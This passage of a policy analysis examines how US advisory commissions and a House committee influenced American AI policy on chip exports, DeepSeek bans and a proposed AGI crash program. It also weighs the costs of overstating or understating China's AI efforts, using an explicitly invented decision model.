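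NSCAI easily passes the first three parts of the test. The laws came after its recommendations, sponsors used its text and credited it by name, and Congress also credited it by name in a statute. The fourth part is less certain. The Pentagon was already expanding its use of AI, and the companies whose executives sat on NSCAI wanted to sell the Pentagon cloud computing. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry who had previously worked at Google, called NSCAI "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry. Some of NSCAI's proposals might well have become law through ordinary lobbying. But Congress would probably not have changed an AI office's reporting line in December 2020 if nobody had given it the text.

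NSCAI had much less success in getting money. Defense One (2021) reported that it wanted annual federal spending on non-defense AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026. Congress had still not provided that much by 2024, when the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) endorsed the target and urged Congress to reach it "as soon as possible". Funding on that scale is harder to win than moving an office, which costs almost nothing and upsets few people.

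### What became of the AGI program

The US-China Commission's proposed AGI program had few of NSCAI's advantages. It would have been extremely expensive, and the commissioners proposed it in half a page, without a budget, a lead agency or a draft bill. Two years later, Congress had not created the program, and there is no public record of an appropriation for it. Two policies from late 2025 look at first like partial successes for the Commission.

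The first is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025 (Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025)). The order puts the Energy Department in charge of a large government AI project and describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Commission's report had also invoked the Manhattan Project a year earlier.

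But the Energy Department wants the mission to double the productivity and impact of American research, using AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. A better tool for designing materials would count as success even if it could do nothing else, whereas the Commission wanted a system that could match people at nearly everything. The president also can't appropriate money by executive order, so the order could not supply the funded, multiyear contracts that the Commission had requested.

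The administration's supporters trace the mission to other policies. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee lists Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the July 2025 AI Action Plan as the mission's background. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, points to the plan's promise to build the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. The Commission's influence isn't needed to explain the Manhattan Project comparison either, because two of the Energy Department's best-known laboratories, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as parts of that project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also mentioned the Apollo program, the other standard comparison for a big government project. The Commission may have made the comparison between AI and the bomb a little more familiar, but there is no good evidence that it influenced the mission in any other way.

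The second policy is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress required in the defense law for fiscal year 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The full text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), requires the committee to study which technologies could lead to AGI, what the Pentagon should do with such systems, and how people could override them. The committee ends in December 2027.

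The committee is a study group with no money to build anything. Its tasks include assessing "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries, evidence of which was missing from the Commission's report. Congress would have had less need to request this assessment if it had accepted the Commission's case. Congress's interest in human override also goes beyond the commissioners' proposal, which did not address the danger of losing control.

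The provision began as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on July 31, 2025, eight months after the Commission's report. His bill called the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but the final law dropped "general." The Commission could plausibly have influenced the provision through Kuiken. He had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, which received the bill, and for Senator Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's AI working group with Rounds and two others.

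The working group's roadmap had already urged Congress in May 2024, six months before the Commission's report, to define AGI better and assess how likely and how dangerous it was. That is the best reason to think Rounds didn't need the Commission. The steering committee resembles the roadmap's proposal much more than a crash program. The Commission may have added to the interest in AGI, but it probably wasn't the source of the law.

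The proposal did change the debate outside government. Reuters reported it on the day of publication, and people who wrote about AI policy had to take a position on it. But prominent people opposed it, and it did not lead to a program. Schmidt was among those who argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, in March 2025, although he had warned for years about Chinese competition. Within a year, the commissioners had moved on to quantum computing.

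The idea could still return, as the proposal for a homeland security agency did. If a Chinese company announced a system that Americans regarded as AGI, members of Congress would look for a plan and could easily find the Commission's. They would then be choosing it under pressure, based on half a page of text.

### Decisions on DeepSeek and chips

The Select Committee's effect on policy is harder to judge because governments did adopt many of the measures it wanted. The table lists the main decisions alongside the committee's reports.

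| Date | Event | Relation to the Select Committee's work |
|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2025 | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi ask the White House to review controls on DeepSeek's chips | Their first public step on DeepSeek |
| January 30 to February 10, 2025 | Italy, Texas, Taiwan, Australia and New York restrict DeepSeek | Before the DeepSeek report |
| Early April 2025 | Commerce requires a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | After the letter, before the report |
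| April 16, 2025 | DeepSeek report | |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to let H20 sales resume | Against the report's advice |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Against the report's advice |
| December 2025 | The defense law tells the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | Consistent with the report |
| January 2026 | The House passes the Remote Access Security Act | Before *Buy What It Can* |
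| April 16, 2026 | *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* | |
| October 2026 | Homeland Security bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Consistent with the DeepSeek report |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | After both reports |

The early bans came before the report was published, so it can't have influenced them. Italy's privacy regulator acted against the DeepSeek app's handling of personal data, while Texas, Taiwan, Australia and New York banned the app from government devices. Officials could read in DeepSeek's privacy policy that it stored data in China. In February 2025, two House members introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. By April, such bans had support from both parties and several foreign governments.

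The Select Committee can more plausibly take credit for the later federal bans. In June 2025 its two leaders introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI from China and other foreign adversaries out of federal agencies. The December defense law was narrower. It singled out DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, and applied only to the Pentagon. The committee probably helped by supplying arguments and keeping DeepSeek in the news. But the February bill shows that Congress was already moving towards a ban, and the Homeland Security ban came 18 months after the report, when officials had much better evidence from government testing. Without the committee, federal agencies would probably still have banned DeepSeek, perhaps a little later.

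### The April 2025 license rule

Chip controls nearly matched the committee's recommendations almost as soon as its report came out. The report recommended restricting the H20, which the Commerce Department had already done. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* places the decision in early April, and Nvidia disclosed it to investors on April 15, the day before the report was published. A press release that described the report and the new rule together could easily have given the impression that the report had caused the rule.

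The January 30 letter could have contributed to the rule, since it went to the White House ten weeks earlier. But the new administration was already looking at tightening export controls, as Randall Schriver pointed out in early February. DeepSeek's release created more of the pressure for tighter controls than anything Congress wrote about it.

The report's more modest recommendations on exports were to give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and to reward people who report violations. Several broader bills were already in committee when the report came out. One, by Senator Josh Hawley, would have banned both importing AI technology from China and exporting it there. The Select Committee's most useful contribution was probably a detailed account of one company that supporters of all these bills could cite.

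### When the president disagrees

The April rule lasted about three months before the administration said it would let H20 sales resume. The administration had changed its view of what the sales were worth, though the committee's evidence about the chip had not weakened. In August, the administration arranged for the government to take a share of the revenue.

Policy also moved against the Commission's advice later that year. In its November 2025 report, the Commission asked Congress to replace the "presumption of denial" for advanced chips with a stricter "policy of denial", according to Breaking Defense. Officials normally refuse licenses under a presumption of denial but can make exceptions, whereas the proposed policy would require them to refuse exports of certain chips that could harm national security. The next month, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese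 buyers, with the government receiving 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department then moved to case-by-case review, which is looser than the presumption the Commission had considered too weak.

The Commerce Department cleared the sale of almost 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including BYD, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, but the listing did not prevent these sales. A similar listing was central to the Select Committee's case against DeepSeek's links to China Mobile.

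The Commission's top recommendation for 2025 was meant to make such reversals harder. U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) proposes combining the offices that run export controls and sanctions, now spread across four departments, into one. The new office would have enforcement powers like the Treasury's and access to live intelligence on smuggling networks. Commissioner Leland Miller said one purpose was to stop national security measures from becoming "a throw in in a trade negotiation". But the office would still answer to the president, who could order it to issue chip export licenses in exchange for something else.

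A president can ignore reports on export controls more easily than reports on most subjects, because existing law leaves decisions about licenses largely to the executive branch. Congress can take those decisions away only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. In late 2025 the Senate passed a modest limit on that power, a measure to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final defense bill after the White House opposed it. They kept the provisions on DeepSeek and the AGI study group, which cost little and did not interfere with the president's trade policy.

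### Rented chips and the 2026 defense bill

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets about a quarter of its AI computing power by remotely using chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to ship top chips to overseas data centers that serve large Chinese customers.

Both China bodies had drawn attention to the problem. The Commission described it in 2024 but didn't recommend a solution. In 2025 it proposed that Chinese customers should only be able to rent some advanced chips through the cloud, not buy them, so that the American owner could check who was using them and report suspicious activity. The Select Committee documented ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia in April 2026. The November rule is aimed at the kind of arrangement the Select Committee described, but it isn't the Commission's proposal.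 The House had passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, before either body had reported on the problem, and passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

The immediate pressure in November came from a scandal. The New York Times had reported that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose registered address was empty. Nvidia's board fired its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him 11 days later, amid a controversy over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud operator under criminal investigation in the United States. This fits Tama's finding about crises. The reports had given Congress reasons to tighten the rules for almost two years, but House Speaker Mike Johnson backed tougher legislation on chip exports only once the scandal was in the news. The reports' main contribution to chip policy is probably that they gave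 lawmakers material to use when that happened.

The committees have set the agenda more clearly on American businesses' use of Chinese models than on governments' use of DeepSeek. Government bans on DeepSeek mostly covered governments' own devices. In April 2026 Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which made private companies' choice of open-weight models a subject for Congress. Few lawmakers had shown much interest in it before. By November the Commission and the two House committees had each proposed restrictions on Chinese models in critical infrastructure. These proposals are too new to have become law, but if Congress adopts one that covers ordinary contractors or power companies, the committees will deserve much more of the credit than they do for the DeepSeek bans.

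At the start of December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for the next defense bill. Adding the remote-access bill would go further than the November rule, which requires a license to ship chips but not to rent out access to them. The House had passed the remote-access bill 369 to 22, far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Senate had not passed its version. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving ahead.

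## What does it cost to overstate or understate a rival's AI program?

Lawmakers tend to use reports on Chinese AI once a crisis has persuaded them to act, when they have little time to check the findings. If the reports overstate China's program, Congress may fund a race that China hasn't entered, and perhaps draw China into it. If they understate it, Congress may fail to prepare for a real program while preparation is still cheap.

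### How alarm can feed a race

Threat inflation means making a danger look larger than the evidence warrants. It does most harm in a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make a rival less safe. The rival responds, and both can end up in more danger although neither wanted a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI often meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix can also find flaws in a rival's.

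In March 2026, reporters learned that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and utilities to find weaknesses it could exploit in a war. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position called this "a response to what's coming out of China". A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) that the United States had long been the "leading source of instability in cyberspace". Each side described itself as responding to the other. If Chinese hackers now probe American grids more often, the Pentagon will have a stronger argument for its plan.

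China responded more concretely to chip controls. The National Security Commission on AI called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the commission's report shaped later policy and who was chosen to carry it out. After Washington tightened its controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, according to Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. But China was retaliating against the controls, and there is no sign that a report alone would have led it to restrict the metals.

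A government that thinks it is losing may also cut safety work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses how rivalry makes governments more willing to risk losing control of an AI. Suppose skipping six months of tests would raise a country's chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points, and its leaders think losing the race would be half as bad as a catastrophic accident. By their own reasoning, they should skip the tests unless testing would cut the chance of an accident by more than 10 points. If the rival is in fact much further behind, skipping the tests might raise the chance of winning by only 2 points, and the leaders should accept no more than 1 point of extra risk. A report that makes the rival look closer than it is can therefore lead sensible people to take a risk they would otherwise refuse.

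One can worry about overstating a rival's AI program and still consider China a danger. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) calls China and Russia very real threats but warns against the habit of finding an arms race in every new technology.

### The objection to an AGI crash program

The best-known strategic criticism of the Commission's AGI proposal came from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who all take competition with China seriously. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and has worked for the Pentagon.

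Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a crash U.S. AI program would work only if China stood by while the United States gained permanent control over it. They expect China to act first, because a government that believes its survival is at stake has little to lose. It could start by spying on the program, then corrupt training runs with cyberattacks, and finally attack data centers. They warn that a program meant to make the United States safer "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions".

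"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the American and Chinese governments should each openly threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate it through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

The objection is about superintelligence, while the Commission asked for AGI. China would have less reason to bomb a program expected to produce something about as capable as an office worker. But the higher of the two thresholds in the Commission's definition is close to superintelligence, and a cautious Chinese planner would probably assume the United States meant the higher one.

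Critics have replied that deterrence by sabotage has its own dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports the approach, because mutual threats would slow both countries down, whereas a race would speed them up. But the paper expresses doubt that threats would stop AI development permanently, and it warns of military escalation, because if developers made their systems very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable.

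The Commission's supporters could also reply that American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and that a Chinese government frightened of American superintelligence would have reason to sabotage them too. Rejecting a government program would not remove that danger, and a government might guard a project better than a company can. This fairly answers the claim that a crash program would create the danger, but it doesn't show that the program would reduce it. Government sponsorship would also make it harder for Beijing to believe that the project's aim was commercial.

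The pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the winner of the race would do next, in a comment that Garrison Lovely added to the critique in Obsolete. If the United States got AGI a year before China, other countries would know that AGI was possible and have every reason to copy it. To keep its lead, Washington would have to hack or bomb their projects, or persuade them to stop. Otherwise it would have a year of fast growth and then face rivals with AGI of their own. Gwern also cited the physicist Steve Hsu, who had returned from meetings in China convinced that nobody there was running a Manhattan Project and that Chinese leaders expected to copy any breakthrough later and profit from it. One traveler's impressions are weak evidence, but Gwern's question needs an answer even if Hsu was wrong, and the commissioners' proposal did not include one.

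### What a missed program could cost

Governments sometimes hide large weapons programs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but that restraint didn't prevent the Soviet buildup. Fear also contributed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet program, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their sites in 1991.

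China would find some parts of an AGI program easier to hide than others. A data center large enough to train a frontier model needs a lot of power and cooling, and satellites can detect it, but a better training method may exist only on a few people's computers. Foreign analysts might therefore track China's computing power fairly well and still miss a discovery that lets China do more with the same chips.

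The argument about a spiral also depends on China reacting to the United States. China published its national AI plan in 2017, long before the Commission proposed an AGI program, and it has economic reasons to want better AI whatever Americans write. To the extent that those reasons drive Chinese decisions, a calmer report would leave Americans less prepared without slowing China down.

Late preparation is expensive, as the cost of removing Huawei's equipment showed. Small rural carriers had kept buying the equipment after Congress's 2012 warning, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report. Discouraging a power company from installing an unsafe AI model now might save it a similar expense.

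Many precautions are useful even if the alarm that prompted them was false. Software companies can repair flaws faster, AI developers can protect their models' weights from thieves, and the government can test foreign models before anyone installs them in a power station. None of this gives China a new reason to fear an attack. If Chinese models turn out to be less capable than feared, American hospitals will still have safer computers. The warning about sabotage complicates this, because if hackers can't damage a data center, a frightened rival might have only missiles left to use against it. Data centers still need protection from criminals, so this is a reason to combine better security with some way of reassuring the rival about what is inside them.

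Both cases are therefore partly right, and they mostly concern different policies. The danger of a spiral is a strong objection to a public bid for supremacy but a weak one to fixing software. According to an article in Lawfare, talk of a race makes policymakers treat small advantages as absolute necessities and skip the cost-benefit analysis they would do for any other technology. The article adds that AI has no finish line comparable to the moon landing.

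### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose Congress has three options: do nothing new, fund protective measures such as better software security, or launch a crash program to build AGI. The numbers below are invented scores for how bad each outcome would be, with 100 for the worst. "Racing" means the Chinese government, not just a few companies, is making an all-out effort to reach AGI first.

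| Policy | Cost if China is racing | Cost if China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 100 | 0 |
| Protective measures | 60 | 5 |
| Crash program | 50 | 35 |

If both countries race, the crash program leads to a loss of 50, because it improves America's chances but also raises the risk of accidents and sabotage. If China isn't racing, there is an even chance that the program provokes it to start, which leads to the same loss of 50. Otherwise the United States wastes money and talent worth 20. The expected loss if China isn't racing is therefore 35, the average of 50 and 20.

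If *p* is the probability that China is racing, the expected costs are:

- No new measures: 100*p*
- Protective measures: 60*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 55*p*
- Crash program: 50*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 35 + 15*p*

| Chance that China is racing | No new measures | Protective measures | Crash program | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 7.8 | 35.8 | No new measures |
| 30% | 30.0 | 21.5 | 39.5 | Protective measures |
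| 90% | 90.0 | 54.5 | 48.5 | Crash program |

Doing nothing new is best below about 11 percent, protective measures are best from there to 75 percent, and the crash program is best above 75 percent.

The 75 percent threshold depends on how China would respond. It would be 60 percent if an American program never provoked China and 82 percent if it always did. The program's effectiveness matters even more in this example. If the cost of a race with a crash program were 30 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. If the cost were 60, the program would do no better than protective measures even if China were certainly racing, so Congress should never choose it. Supporters of a crash program therefore have to argue both that China is racing and that the program would work.

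The example also shows the cost of each mistake. If the true chance is 5 percent and a report persuades Congress that it is 90, Congress launches the crash program, which costs 30.8 units more than the best policy. If the true chance is 90 percent and Congress thinks it is 5, Congress does nothing, which costs 41.5 units more than the best policy. Understating the danger is the worse mistake here only because the example sets the cost of being unprepared at 100. If that cost were 80, overstating would be worse.

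The Commission's 2024 report gave no probability that China was racing for AGI. A reader could accept all its claims about Chinese chips and models and still believe the chance was 5, 30 or 90 percent, and each belief leads to a different policy. Even a rough estimate would have helped. "Unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale (20 to 45 percent) falls entirely within the range of probabilities that favors protective measures. "Likely" (55 to 80 percent) rules out doing nothing and favors protective measures over most of its range. Jacob Helberg said without qualification that China "is racing," which supports the crash program if the program would work.

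It can be worth gathering more information before Congress decides. If the chance of a race is 30 percent, the best policy without further information has an expected cost of 21.5 units. With perfect intelligence, Congress would launch the crash program in the 30 percent of cases in which China was racing and do nothing in the rest, at an expected cost of 15. Perfect intelligence would therefore be worth up to 6.5 units, more than the protective measures cost when China isn't racing. Real intelligence is never perfect, so it would be worth less, but this is still a good argument for the closer study of Chinese AI that Jacob Stokes recommended to the Commission in 2024.

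### How Beijing reads the Commission

The Commission tried to get some of that information in person in July 2026, when Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken led a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and business representatives, but China's biggest technology companies gave it "the cold shoulder" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, South China Morning Post). Kuiken said the lack of meetings with them was "itself a data point".

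A refusal to meet the commissioners is hard to interpret, because a company with a secret AGI project would refuse, but so would one that was afraid of sanctions. The delegation arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. David Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, was quoted in 观察者网's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026) as pointing out that anything an executive told the commissioners could end up in the annual report as a reason for new restrictions. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, said that China regards the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral investigator, and sees more risk than benefit in letting executives speak frankly to it.

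That description of the Commission is accurate. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), published on a news site of the state-run Economic Daily, reminded readers that the Commission had called for tighter export controls and more sanctions in 2025. An American company would probably be just as reluctant to show its laboratories to a Chinese body that had proposed sanctions against its industry.

The Commission's advice therefore makes its own research harder. Strong recommendations make Chinese companies less willing to talk, which leaves the commissioners more dependent on American companies and on guesses about what China is hiding. Few members of Congress still go to China, so they can do little to correct those guesses from experience. CSIS's *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels* describes Senator Steve Daines, who made two trips in 2026, as an outlier. *US congressional group plans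 annual visits to China after trade trip* (Li, 2026) reports that the commissioners want to go back every year. Alibek's change of mind about the American weapons program suggests that such visits can correct mistaken guesses, if the hosts show their visitors anything important.

The Chinese government's public responses to the Commission have changed little over the years. In 2017 its foreign ministry dismissed that year's report as "irresponsible comments" from a group with "long-held and deeply rooted biases" (Bi 2017, *China Calls U.S. Report On Trade Ties 'Irresponsible'*). The ministry's Hong Kong office attacked the November 2026 report over its treatment of Hong Kong's security laws and business environment (The Standard, *Beijings Hong Kong office slams US report*), although the report also had a chapter on AI.

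Beijing criticizes American intelligence agencies in almost the same words it uses for the Commission. In March 2025 it called the agencies' annual threat assessment "irresponsible and biased" (Zhou, 2025, *China slams US report calling Beijing a top threat*). Chinese spokespeople would probably keep denouncing the Commission even if it adopted the agencies' analytic standards. The change would mainly benefit American readers.

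Chinese officials' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe, and almost nothing is known about whether these reports alter their decisions. Some officials seem to know what the Commission writes. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), Schriver said that the delegation's hosts had disagreed with the Commission's annual report. But no public Chinese document shows that the government started, enlarged or sped up an AI program because of an American commission's report.

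Events after November 2024 don't suggest that the call for a Manhattan Project frightened Beijing into a race. Chinese leaders kept promoting practical uses of AI in 2025, and Congress never funded the crash program, so Beijing had little to respond to. But a secret response would not appear in public documents, and outsiders may not learn of one until a Chinese official or scientist describes it, as Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons program.
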